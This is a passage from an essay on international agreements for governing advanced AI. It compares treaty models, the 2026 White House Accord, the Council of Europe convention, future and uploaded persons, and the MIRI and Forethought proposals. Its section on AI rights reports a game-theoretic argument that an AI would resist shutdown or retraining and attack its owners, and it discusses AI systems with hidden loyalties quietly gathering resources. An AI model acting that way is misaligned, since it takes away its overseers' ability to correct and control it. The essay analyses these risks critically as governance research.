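| Chemical weapons laws | States, and through them companies and individuals | Treaty, then national criminal and trade law | National courts for companies | States can leave at 90 days' notice in extraordinary circumstances; companies can't opt out |
| Intelsat, 1973–2001 | States and their chosen operators | A treaty and a linked operating agreement | Arbitration | Three months' notice |
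| Seabed exploration | States and contractors | Law of the Sea Convention, a contract and the sponsor's law | A special chamber of the sea tribunal; commercial arbitration for some contract disputes | One year's notice for states; contractors can give up their contracts but still owe existing debts |
| ILO treaties | States that ratify | Treaty and national labour law | ILO inquiries, then possibly the International Court of Justice | Usually a one-year window every ten years |
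| Bangladesh Accord, 2013 | Brands and unions | Private contract | A joint committee, then arbitration | Expired after five years; brands could decline to renew |

Chemical weapons laws are the best model for binding someone who refuses to cooperate, and the Bangladesh Accord gives outsiders the most direct way to enforce a company's promises. An AI treaty could combine the two. States would forbid anyone to run the most powerful systems without a licence, and a company could get one only by signing a contract that let unions, other governments or public-interest groups take it to arbitration. Seabed mining already works partly like this, since treaty parties can't lawfully let a company mine without a contract. But someone must be able to sign the contract or bring the claim, and people who don't exist yet can't do either.

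### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 gives outsiders no comparable right. Trump signed it with leaders of OpenAI, Google and four other companies. According to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but didn't sign.

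The Accord isn't a treaty, because only one government is involved. It isn't legally enforceable as a contract either, and Trump called it "morally binding". Users, workers and foreign governments can't take a company to arbitration under it, and a company can leave simply by no longer complying. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

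The wording does express a firm intention. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the companies as committing to the controls "regardless of whether this is required", and the signatories as accepting that "it may make sense to codify these steps". The promises might also have some indirect legal effect. American consumer law forbids companies to deceive the public, so a company that claimed to have outside auditors and had none could face a case. But the case would be over the false claim, so a company that openly dropped its auditors would face less risk.

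Trump also called the Accord "almost like a constitution". Basu (2026) took up the comparison for Axios in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* and summed up one of the terms as "police yourselves". A constitution normally limits the government too, but all four layers of control in the Accord apply to companies. None restricts what the President may do with their systems, so the Accord does nothing about a head of state who demands loyal military AI.

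The companies could turn their promises into a contract without waiting for Congress. They would need to state exactly what each must do, name someone outside the industry who could bring a claim, accept arbitration and fix a minimum term. Competition regulators may object when rivals agree to hold back their products, so the contract might need official permission. The promise of outside audits would be a sensible place to start because it is specific and wouldn't stop any company from competing.

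### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has produced a treaty on AI. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe says 68 representatives of civil society, universities and industry took part in drafting it, but none of them can be a party because only states and the European Union can join.

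The convention isn't in force because it needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states. The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories in October 2026, among them the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Only the European Union had ratified, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU isn't a member state of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from member states. If the last of them arrived on 10 January 2027, the convention would enter into force on 1 May.

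Governments have been readier to sign the Council of Europe's AI convention than to ratify it. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, counted eleven Council of Europe members among the signatories. By October 2026 there were fifteen, and none had ratified. Portfolio's Hungarian article *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* ("Easy to sign, harder to keep", 2026) reports the lawyer Mujib Jimoh's term for this, "expressive hard law". The convention has the form of a binding treaty, but for now it mostly lets governments show what they support. The article suggests that some governments hesitate because domestic approval is slow, and others because ratification would activate a conference of the parties that interprets the text and monitors what they do.

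If the convention enters into force, it will bind states in how their public authorities use AI. For private companies, each party can either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the principles, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU will rely on its own AI Act. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the treatment of the private sector to limit the convention's effect. A party that did nothing about risks from private companies would still be in breach.

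Article 5 comes closest to the problem of sole control. Parties must try to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of judges. But the convention doesn't cover national defence or most research on systems that aren't yet available for use, and parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. A robot army loyal to a president could fall under the defence exception, and a superintelligence that Marta was still developing under the research exception.

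People whose rights an AI system violates would complain to their own national authorities, and each party would have to set up independent oversight at home. States would settle disputes with one another by negotiation or any other peaceful method they chose, with no compulsory court. A party could leave with three to four months' notice. The girl in Azerbaijan would gain no rights against her own government, because Azerbaijan hasn't signed.

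Companies can cooperate with the Council of Europe without becoming parties to the convention. Microsoft, for example, signed a cooperation agreement with the Council of Europe (2026) to promote human rights in the use of AI.

Singapore has since proposed a wider treaty, a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that nobody has settled whether an international body would have its own enforcement powers or leave enforcement to national governments. If governments were responsible for enforcement, which countries joined would matter more than the wording. Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, and neither country would have a duty under the convention to make its companies obey unless it joined.

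## Representing future persons and people who can be copied

Suppose every state joined a treaty that barred anyone from running a superintelligence without a joint council's approval. A woman born in 2080 would live under it all her life, but nobody could ask for her consent before it took effect. She couldn't bargain over the terms either, because people who don't exist yet have nothing to offer and can't threaten anyone. If the treaty gave her no say over AI, she couldn't sue until many of the people responsible were dead.

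Courts sometimes let living people represent future ones. In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), the Philippine Supreme Court allowed a group of children to challenge logging licences on behalf of "generations yet unborn". Later Filipinos will presumably want forests much as people do now. It is harder to guess what future people will want from an AI treaty, partly because the treaty would affect who comes to exist. If it let uploads copy themselves freely, there might be billions of people who would never exist under a ban on copying.

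### The non-identity problem

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argues that major policies affect which people will exist. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A major policy changes who meets whom and when they have children. After a century or two, almost everyone alive will be someone who would not have existed without the policy.

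Parfit imagines a community that adopts a policy of using up its natural resources. Life is slightly better for a couple of centuries and then much worse for a long time. The people who live in the bad centuries still have lives worth living, and they would never have existed if the community had conserved its resources. So it is hard to name anyone the policy made worse off.

Suppose governments sign a careless agreement in 2030 that leaves one company in permanent control of AI. A woman born in 2080 has a comfortable life but no say in anything important. Under a better agreement, her parents would probably never have met, so she can't complain that the careless one made her worse off.

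Parfit still objected to depletion. He thought that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would otherwise have lived. Under this principle, the careless agreement is objectionable even if it has no victim. The principle is less helpful when the numbers differ, as they would under a treaty about copying. Parfit looked for a theory that covered those cases but didn't find one that satisfied him.

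The woman may also have a complaint that doesn't depend on comparing two lives. Gregory Kavka, in *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982), describes a couple who have a child only because a rich man will pay them to hand it over as a slave. The child wouldn't exist without the deal, and may even be glad to be alive, but the deal still wrongs the child. The same is true if a company copies Ana, the uploaded woman, only because the law lets it own the copy.

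The problem doesn't arise for people who already exist. A child who is five in 2026 will be the same person at 59 in 2080, and Ana will still be Ana if a host pauses her for fifty years. Some philosophers go further than Parfit and say we have duties only to existing people. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that on a strict version of this view, nobody has a moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of later generations, which most people find unacceptable. Shulman and Bostrom think it more plausible to give existing people some extra weight.

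Parfit's non-identity problem rules out one kind of complaint, but there are still good reasons to represent future people. The drafters could make governments owe the duties to whoever turns out to exist.

### What the law offers now

*In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989), by the legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss, sets out a principle of intergenerational equity under which each generation is both a trustee of the planet for later ones and a beneficiary entitled to use it. Each must preserve a wide range of options, pass the planet on in no worse condition than it received it, and give its own members fair access to what they inherited. The rights belong to a generation as a group, so they don't depend on which individuals make it up. A permanent grant of control over AI would violate the duty to preserve options even if the controller governed well.

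Brown Weiss's theory isn't law, and the binding legal texts that draw on similar ideas cover very little. The seabed mining rules, for example, apply only to the deep seabed, which they treat as the common heritage of mankind. The Moon Agreement (1979) applies the same idea to the Moon and expressly protects future generations, but it has fewer than twenty parties, which don't include the United States, Russia or China. Common heritage has also worked only for places that nobody owned. A superintelligence would probably belong to a company from the day it was built, so governments would have to take control away from its owner, which is much harder than agreeing to leave something unowned.

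Human rights experts wrote the *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (2023), which aren't legally binding. They argue that human rights treaties contain no time limit, so states already have duties to people who will live later, but that this gives no embryo or fetus a right to be born. A treaty on uploads would need a similar distinction. Ana's next copy has no claim to be created, but once she exists she has the same claims as anyone else.

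In September 2024, UN members adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, promising to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. It is a General Assembly resolution, so it creates no legal duties. Governments plan to review their progress in the Assembly session that begins in September 2028.

In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice held that states must have due regard for future generations when they carry out their climate duties. It treated intergenerational equity as a guide to interpreting those duties, which already bind states even though advisory opinions don't. The court also said that states owe climate duties to one another in common, so a state can bring a claim even if it has suffered no special harm.

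A court could not transfer this to AI without a duty about AI to interpret. The council treaty could create such a duty and let any party sue over a breach that would mainly hurt people not yet born. That would need only a sentence or two in the text, plus the parties' consent to a court's jurisdiction.

### Ruling from the grave

A treaty could also protect future people so firmly that they couldn't change its terms. Edmund Burke argued in 1790 that the English Parliament of 1688 had bound the nation and its descendants to the monarchy for ever. Thomas Paine replied in *Rights of Man* (1791) that no generation owns the generations after it, and called "governing beyond the grave" the most insolent of tyrannies.

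In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson turned the same objection into a rule. He calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about nineteen years, and concluded that every law and constitution should expire after that time. He didn't think a power of repeal was enough, because factions and special interests would obstruct its use.

Madison answered that people sometimes take on debts for the benefit of their descendants, who can fairly help to repay them. He also feared violent struggles whenever a constitution was about to lapse. An AI treaty would be especially prone to this. If a ban on superintelligence ended on a known date, companies and armies would spend the years before it preparing to build one as soon as the ban ended.

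If the people who signed the treaty uploaded themselves, most of them might never die, and Jefferson's rule would then never require the treaty to expire. They could still be defending it in person after a thousand years. The objection to a permanent treaty is that it shuts later people out of decisions, and this applies whether or not the signatories are dead.

The best argument for permanence is that wars and revolutions could also speed up in a society of fast digital minds. If there were one such upheaval a century and society sped up a thousandfold, there would be ten a year. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, therefore conclude that humans will need extremely stable peace and protection of their property.

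The same paper warns against making many specific permanent choices early, especially any that could remove people's desire to reverse them. A treaty can follow both pieces of advice if its permanent part is short. A rule that nobody may own another person is a good candidate for that part, unlike a limit on the size of training runs.

### Trustees, review dates, expiry clauses and amendment thresholds

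The most direct way to represent people who can't speak is to appoint someone to speak for them. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who advises public bodies and examines their decisions but can't overrule them. Such offices are easy to remove, and the people they represent can't vote to keep them. Israel's parliament created a commission for future generations in 2001 and let it lapse after one term. Hungary had an independent commissioner from 2008, then merged the post into a general ombudsman's office in 2012.

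A treaty could make the position of a trustee for future people more secure, but giving the trustee too much power would be dangerous. If 100 billion people will live in the coming centuries and each counts equally, a trustee who casts their votes could overrule everyone alive today. The trustee would then have sole control, and the people represented could not instruct or dismiss the trustee. A safer treaty would let several trustees demand information, delay a decision for a fixed time and go to court, while living people keep the final vote.

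A review date requires governments to reconsider a treaty, but the treaty stays in force if they can't agree. An expiry clause ends the treaty unless they renew it, which gives more power to anyone who wants it to end. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a 25-year term, and in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely. States without nuclear weapons used the occasion to obtain a stronger review process. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension and expired in February 2026.

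The two clauses suit different parts of an agreement. Powers should expire unless people renew them. If the council gained an emergency power to seize a data centre, for example, that power could end after two years. Protections, such as the rule against sole control, should continue until people change them, so that they don't end just because governments missed a deadline.

If the treaty had 100 parties and amendments required unanimity, a single government could keep an outdated rule forever. With a three-quarters threshold, 26 would have to object to block a change. Technical limits need to be even easier to amend, because better algorithms would soon make a fixed compute limit too loose. Removing someone's basic rights should be much harder, and perhaps impossible.

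A treaty like this could work for the woman born in 2080, because she would inherit some protections, could change most of the rest, and could let old powers lapse. But this assumes that each person gets one vote and nobody can manufacture voters.

### An upload with a million votes

Leo, an upload, is one of a million voters in a small country. He makes 1,000,001 copies of himself just before an election. He and his copies now have 1,000,002 votes, and everyone else has 999,999. If the others split 51 to 49, he would need only about 20,000 copies to reverse the result.

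Bostrom and Shulman see changing one-person-one-vote and regulating the creation of new minds as the only two ways to deal with this. Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing any such rule by asking whether we would accept it for humans with the same abilities. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, most societies would limit how often they did it. So a limit on copying isn't necessarily prejudice against digital people. The table shows how some possible rules would affect Leo.

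| Rule | Votes held by Leo and his copies | Does he get a majority? |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 1,000,002 | Yes, at once |
| One vote per lineage | 1 | No |
| Leo divides his vote among his copies | 1 | No |
| Copies wait 18 years before voting | 1, then 1,000,002 | Yes, after 18 years |
| Each person may make one copy a year | 1,048,576 after 20 years | Yes, if every copy also copies itself |

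A lineage is an uploaded mind together with all the copies descended from the same scan. Giving each lineage one vote is simple, but it permanently treats what could be a million people as one person. Suppose one copy becomes a monk and another an arms dealer, and they haven't spoken for fifty years. They would still have to agree on how to cast the lineage's single vote. If the majority within the lineage decided, each could make more copies of himself to outvote the other, so Leo's election problem would recur within the lineage.

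Dividing the vote avoids this. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who makes copies might have to share their voting power with them. When Leo makes one copy, each has half a vote. If the monk then copies himself, he and his copy split his half, so together they have no more voting power than the arms dealer. But after twenty rounds in which everyone copies themselves once, each person holds only about a millionth of a vote, despite having done nothing to deserve so small a share.

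A waiting period gives copies time to become different people and stops Leo from winning next week's election, but he could still win a later one if he is willing to wait. The law would also have to specify whether the period is measured in calendar time or in time the copy experiences. For a copy that runs at 100 times human speed, 18 years of experience takes about 66 days, while 18 calendar years would mean experiencing 1,800 years before it can vote.

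Limits on copying address the cause, but they have to be strict. Shulman and Bostrom mention a quota of permits and a bond large enough to cover the new person's needs. If a copy needed $1,000 of computing a year and the bond covered fifty years, a million copies would cost about $50 billion. Leo couldn't afford that, but Marta could, so a bond alone would let the rich buy elections.

Some people will copy themselves illegally whatever the limit is. Bostrom and Shulman would allow measures that reduce the political power of illegal copies, so that nobody gains by making them. This is hard on the copies, who broke no law themselves, but it is defensible if they lose only some of their voting power and keep every protection against deletion, forced work and editing.

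Rules about lineages also fail when the new minds aren't copies of anyone. A company could build a million AI systems that have different memories and personalities but all reliably support Marta. Emma, the emulation built from scans of thousands of volunteers, doesn't belong to a single lineage.

A combination would work better than any single rule. Copies could begin with a divided vote and apply for a full one after many calendar years of independent life. The country could also cap the full votes it gave to digital minds of every kind at, say, 1,000 a year. Leo would then need about a thousand years to reach a majority, even if his copies received every one. Some deserving people would wait a very long time, so their basic rights mustn't depend on having a vote.

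Copying would matter much more in a council where votes followed population than in one where each state had one vote, because a country of five million could overtake India by hosting 1.5 billion copies. The council would need a rule about which digital residents count, and it should settle that rule before any state has digital residents and could gain from how they are counted.

### Sharing resources with minds that need less and gain more

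Dividing one vote among a person's copies protects an election, but dividing one income among them would be disastrous. Suppose everyone receives $40,000 a year from the wealth that AI creates. If Leo had to share his payment with 1,000,001 copies, each would get about four cents, too little to keep any of them running. The bond works better for income because it makes Leo provide for people before he creates them.

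Without a rule like this, copying could impoverish everyone. If there were a hundred digital minds for every human and all shared the fund equally, the payment would fall from $40,000 to about $396. Shulman and Bostrom expect that unlimited copying would drive an equal payment below what a human needs to survive, towards the much lower cost of running a digital mind.

Sharing resources according to who benefits most, instead of equally, could be even worse for humans. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case where the energy that supports one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. They call a being that gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources a "super-beneficiary". The philosopher Robert Nozick called such beings "utility monsters" and used them as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being.

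Digital minds could become super-beneficiaries in several ways. Some would think faster and fit more experience into each calendar year. Others might feel pleasures as intense as the worst human pains. Shulman and Bostrom suspect that evolution gave humans stronger pains than pleasures because a few seconds in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal gains it nearly as much. An engineer wouldn't have to preserve that imbalance. If well-being consists in getting what you want, a mind could also be a super-beneficiary because its only desire is already satisfied, such as a desire for there to be at least fourteen stars.

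That last case is a good reason not to distribute resources according to one theory of well-being. People who disagree about whether the star-lover is doing well can still agree on how to divide resources. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. Someone who cares only about total well-being loses almost nothing by accepting the third option. Shulman and Bostrom think it could also be more than 90% as good for humans as keeping everything, because the economy would be much larger.

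At the 2017 level of world output, 0.01% is about a dollar a year for each person. If the economy grew a millionfold, 0.01% would be more than $1 million each for the 2018 population. A treaty that fixed only a percentage could leave people to starve before the economy grew enough to make them rich, so it should guarantee a minimum income before dividing the surplus.

The right percentage is also very uncertain. In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman suggest, with decreasing confidence, that everyone should get at least a fantastically good life, that each person should get at least a quadrillionth of all reachable resources, and that present humanity should control perhaps 10% of the total. For eight billion people, the quadrillionths add up to less than a thousandth of one per cent, so the last two figures differ by a factor of more than 10,000. Given that range, it would be foolish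 to fix the shares of distant galaxies now, but a minimum income for everyone alive is easier to agree on.

The bargain would be harder to keep once humans were a small minority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who are happy and want to protect the bargain. They defend this partly by arguing that a programmer has to give a new mind some preferences, so no choice is neutral. But whoever chose those preferences would be choosing the future electorate. If Marta chose them, she could keep her power through fair elections. The method would be acceptable only if many independent groups supervised it and the new minds could later change their views.

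### Could AI systems hold rights?

Another possibility is that AI systems that aren't copies of anyone should have legal rights because this would make humans safer. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes that AI systems at least as capable as humans should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who injure them. Companies already have these rights without anyone having to decide whether they are conscious.

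Their argument starts from the present law, under which an AI is its owner's property. If its goals differ from the owner's, the owner will want to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI will have a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the situation with made-up payoffs, with the human's first in each pair:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
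| **Humans leave the AI alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 when it could have had 3,000. A promise not to attack doesn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it afterwards. A legal right not to be switched off doesn't help much either, since the AI knows that humans could gain by taking that right away.

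Trade gives each side a reason not to attack the other. If each exchange, such as computing time for a new medicine, is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 exchanges each has earned 5,001, more than it could get from a successful attack. Courts can enforce small contracts like these, and they can punish an AI that owns property by fining it.

This works only if both sides value the future highly. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would generally just mean more exchanges are needed, but this holds only if the discount is very small. If each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, and attacking yields more. Billions of quick exchanges might keep the discount per exchange small enough, but the argument is less robust than the example suggests.

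A treaty that relies on trade also requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour may sensibly pay an accountant $300 to do her taxes, even if she could do them faster herself. Similarly, an AI that is short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers. But if it is short of energy, people compete with it for that energy, and it would do better to let them starve. Whether trade can support the treaty therefore depends on which resource runs out first.

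An AI could use its wealth to buy weapons or make itself more capable. Salib and Goldstein answer that an AI strong enough for this to matter could probably gain power illegally anyway, and would have strong reason to attack at once if it could not hold wealth legally. They would also forbid it to improve itself without human oversight and require it to report how it uses its computing power. These conditions are sensible, but a lawful bank account would still make it easier for an AI to gather resources unnoticed.

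The greater danger for an agreement on shared control is that an AI might secretly work for someone. If one person owned a hundred AI systems with hidden loyalties, and each gained the right to hold property and sign contracts, that person could control them all while presenting them as independent traders. So no AI should receive these rights until outside auditors have tested it for hidden loyalties, and those tests aren't yet reliable.

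Rights could also prevent people from repairing a dangerous system if every change required the system's consent. As a partial answer, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that people could restrict risky early systems, save enough data to reconstruct them, and compensate them once it was safe to do so. They think it may be reasonable to spend around 0.1% of the cost of running a system on storing this data.

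Salib and Goldstein take no firm view on whether AI systems should vote, and note that foreign companies can enforce contracts without voting. On grounds of human safety, they oppose giving AI systems a right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their thoughts private, though they accept that the welfare of AI systems may matter too. These limits would be much harder to justify for Ana, who was a person with private thoughts before anyone scanned her and would be at her host's mercy without that privacy. An agreement should recognise uploads of particular people as persons from the start and decide about other digital minds as evidence about them improves.

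Salib and Goldstein would rather grant AI rights too early than too late, because an early grant shows that humans mean to cooperate. They think people could still withdraw the rights after a frightening incident, but this may be harder than they expect once AI systems employ millions of voters. A fixed expiry date wouldn't solve the problem, because in their model cooperation lasts only if neither side knows when it will end. If both sides knew the rights would lapse in nineteen years, each would have a reason to attack just before the other did. Regular reviews, with the rights continuing unless the AI has broken its duties, would avoid setting such a date.

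## Proposed agreements: prohibition, joint project, shared ownership

Several people have published proposals for an agreement on advanced AI. Some proposals would ban anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. Others would have a group of governments build it together, or let people worldwide buy shares in the company that builds it.

The most detailed proposed prohibition is the November 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the risks of superintelligence. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a joint project called "Intelsat for AGI", named after the satellite organisation. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes wide share ownership instead.

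| | Prohibition | Joint project | Shared ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | States, led by the US and China | Nine founding states; other states and large companies can join | Anyone who can buy shares, and the host government |
| Who votes | A council that starts with the US and China | Member states, by shareholding | Shareholders, with extra votes for some shares |
| What it forbids | Superintelligence, large training runs and some research | Very large training runs without the project's approval | Whatever the host government forbids |
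| Who benefits | Everyone can keep using today's AI, but only parties may run large chip clusters | Shareholders; 10% of shares go to countries in good standing | Shareholders, and governments through taxes |
| How to leave | Twelve months' notice and the loss of large chip clusters | No exit clause | Sell the shares |
| Uploaded persons | No provision | No provision | Bostrom leaves digital minds to a later stage |
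| Future persons | No representative; a review every three years | No representative; permanent terms due by 2045 at the latest | No representative |

### A prohibition run by two governments

Under the MIRI draft, each party promises not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone on its territory from doing so. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so in practice the treaty limits compute. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The limit for further training of an existing model is lower, at 10^23 FLOP.

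Training GPT-4 took about twenty times as much compute as the ban would allow, and training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still make AI for particular jobs, such as driving cars or diagnosing diseases.

The parties would have to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues reason that illegal training on unmonitored hardware would then be too slow to be worth trying. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second and would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But they could reach 10^23 FLOP, the limit for further training of an existing model, in about 73 days, so a small company could break that rule on unmonitored hardware.

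Better algorithms would gradually make these limits less effective, and progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. So they would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research into more efficient AI chips. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

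An Executive Council would set policy and appoint the head of a technical body, which would run the system from day to day. The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and MIRI's *Summary* says these may "perhaps ultimately" be the only ones. The Council acts by consensus, and either member can veto what the technical body does. Other parties can join its debates if invited, but they have no vote. They can propose amendments, which the Council may ignore, but any amendment it adopts binds all parties. The Vienna Convention lets a treaty set this rule, though by default an amendment binds only the states that accept it.

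The two vetoes make the ban hard to tighten as well as to weaken. Suppose someone discovers a way to cut the compute needed for training tenfold, and the head of the technical body immediately lowers the limit to 10^23 FLOP. Emergency changes last thirty days, so if the United States wants to keep the new limit and China doesn't, the limit returns to 10^24 FLOP on day 31.

The treaty would move a good deal of control from other countries to the United States and China. If a Brazilian hospital wanted to use 10^23 FLOP to train a diagnostic model, it would have to report its code and data in advance. According to MIRI, it would also need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Brazil would be invited to a review conference every three years but would have no vote on these rules.

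Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse the power to centralise chips and track researchers. They reply that the present path is much more dangerous, because a private company will probably build the first superintelligence, and perhaps one to ten people will control it. They also argue that a small council can change the rules quickly, and that the United States and China would dominate any agreement on AI anyway.

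This is a good answer while the ban lasts, because a council that can only forbid things has far less power than someone who commands a superintelligence. But the Council can amend any part of the treaty, so the United States and China could agree to lift the ban for themselves and keep it for everyone else. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting it, including years of proven success in alignment research and a globally monitored development project, but leave the details open. It would be safer to let the Council tighten the ban but require a vote of all the parties to lift it.

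A state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and say that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. During those months it must hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Leaving would not free it to build superintelligence, since the other parties could still act to stop it. The Council would supervise this process, which could work for a small country but is hard to imagine for one of the Council's own two members. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let each of the two governments permanently disable the other's clusters, but left them out of the draft.

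The draft has no provision for uploaded persons, but its rules would probably apply to them by accident. It defines AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, and Ana fits that definition. Since her emulation would need thousands of chips, she would have to live in a monitored facility. The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises an AI's parameters by a learning method, which could include the changes in her emulated brain's connections as she learned. Suppose running her takes 10^16 operations per second and a court counts her whole life as training. She would reach the training limit after about three years and two months, and her host would then have to stop running her.

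Scher and colleagues can't have intended this. They say their definition of AI may be too broad, but their examples are spellcheckers and image recognition. They also name connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons, as a field the treaty might one day restrict if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. A sentence exempting emulations of particular people from the definition would solve most of the problem, if another part of the treaty protected the emulations.

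A woman born in 2080 would benefit from the treaty if it had prevented human extinction. But the treaty has no end date, and nobody on the Council would have a duty to consider her interests.

### Who can outvote whom in "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's joint project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. Its founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with each other, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are among the most important countries for making chips. Forethought leaves out Taiwan, which is at least as important, to make it easier for China to join later. Members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI limit.

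The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that hadn't attempted forbidden training runs or attacked members. The remaining 23% would be for sale to new members. Votes would be proportional to shares. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, while major ones would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

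The table assumes that every share carries a vote and that the eight smaller founders hold equal amounts, a little under two points each.

| Who is in favour | Votes out of 100 | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US alone | 52 | Passes | Fails |
| The US and five other founders | About 61 | Passes | Fails, too few votes |
| All nine founders | 67 | Passes | Passes |
| The US and everyone outside the founding group | 85 | Passes | Fails, only one founder |
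| Everyone except the US | 48 | Fails | Fails |

The United States could make ordinary decisions even if every other country objected. Forethought's list of major decisions includes choosing the company, setting limits on the AI's values, deploying a model and amending the treaty. Starting a training run and appointing a chief executive aren't on the list, so the United States could do both alone, as long as it followed a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes.

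On major decisions, the United States could block any proposal but would need another 14⅔ points to pass one. The other eight founders hold 15 points together, so without outside support it would need all of them. With only five of them, it would need about 5.3 points from other countries. Any four founders could block a major decision, even though the four smallest might hold only 7.5 points together.

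Countries outside the founding group could not block a major decision, even together. Blocking one would take more than 33⅓ points, and they would have only 33 if they bought every share on sale. If China and India joined, invested heavily and voted with every other newcomer, the founders would still outvote them 67 to 33.

Forethought's summary of the plan includes the requirement for six founders to agree, but its draft treaty omits it and requires only two-thirds of the votes. The omission would matter because companies can buy shares but only countries can vote. If companies bought 22 of the 23 points on sale, 78 voting points would be left. The United States, with 52, would hold exactly two-thirds of them and could amend the treaty by itself.

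The same problem would arise on the first day. Before anyone had bought any of the 23 points, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%. The rule about founders should therefore be in the treaty itself, with a clause to stop the United States from removing it alone.

The project would share its profits more widely than its votes. Suppose it pays out $1 trillion a year, and 180 countries with 7.5 billion people share the 10% reserved for countries in good standing. Half of that 10% is split equally between countries and half by population. Azerbaijan, with about 10 million people, would get roughly $344 million. If its government passed it all on, the village girl in Bostrom and colleagues' example would get $34. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would get almost $28,000 per person. India would get about $7 per person, and the United States around $1,500 per person from its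 52%.

Countries in good standing would also get AI services and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other countries would be shut out of all AI-related trade. Deciding who is in good standing is a major decision, so the founders could expel a country that had no vote on it.

The draft treaty has no exit clause, so under the Vienna Convention a member might not be able to leave. But the arrangement is temporary, and members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of building AGI, or in 2045 if that came first. This gives today's children a chance to influence the final terms. By then, though, the United States could have majority control of a working AGI, and the other members would have much less bargaining power. The treaty does not mention uploaded persons, and nobody represents people born after the permanent terms are settled.

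Forethought's proposal calls its small group of founders unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world, but defends it as possibly the only version the United States would accept. The author also expects a coalition of democracies to be safer than a single one, because each government would fear the others and insist on checks. This is a fair argument for preferring the plan to an all-American project, but a weaker one for preferring it to several competing companies, since the project is supposed to have a monopoly on AGI for at least a short time. *An international project to develop AGI*, a footnoted version of the same piece, says the author has become more hesitant about the idea, partly because companies might solve the alignment problem for ordinary commercial reasons.

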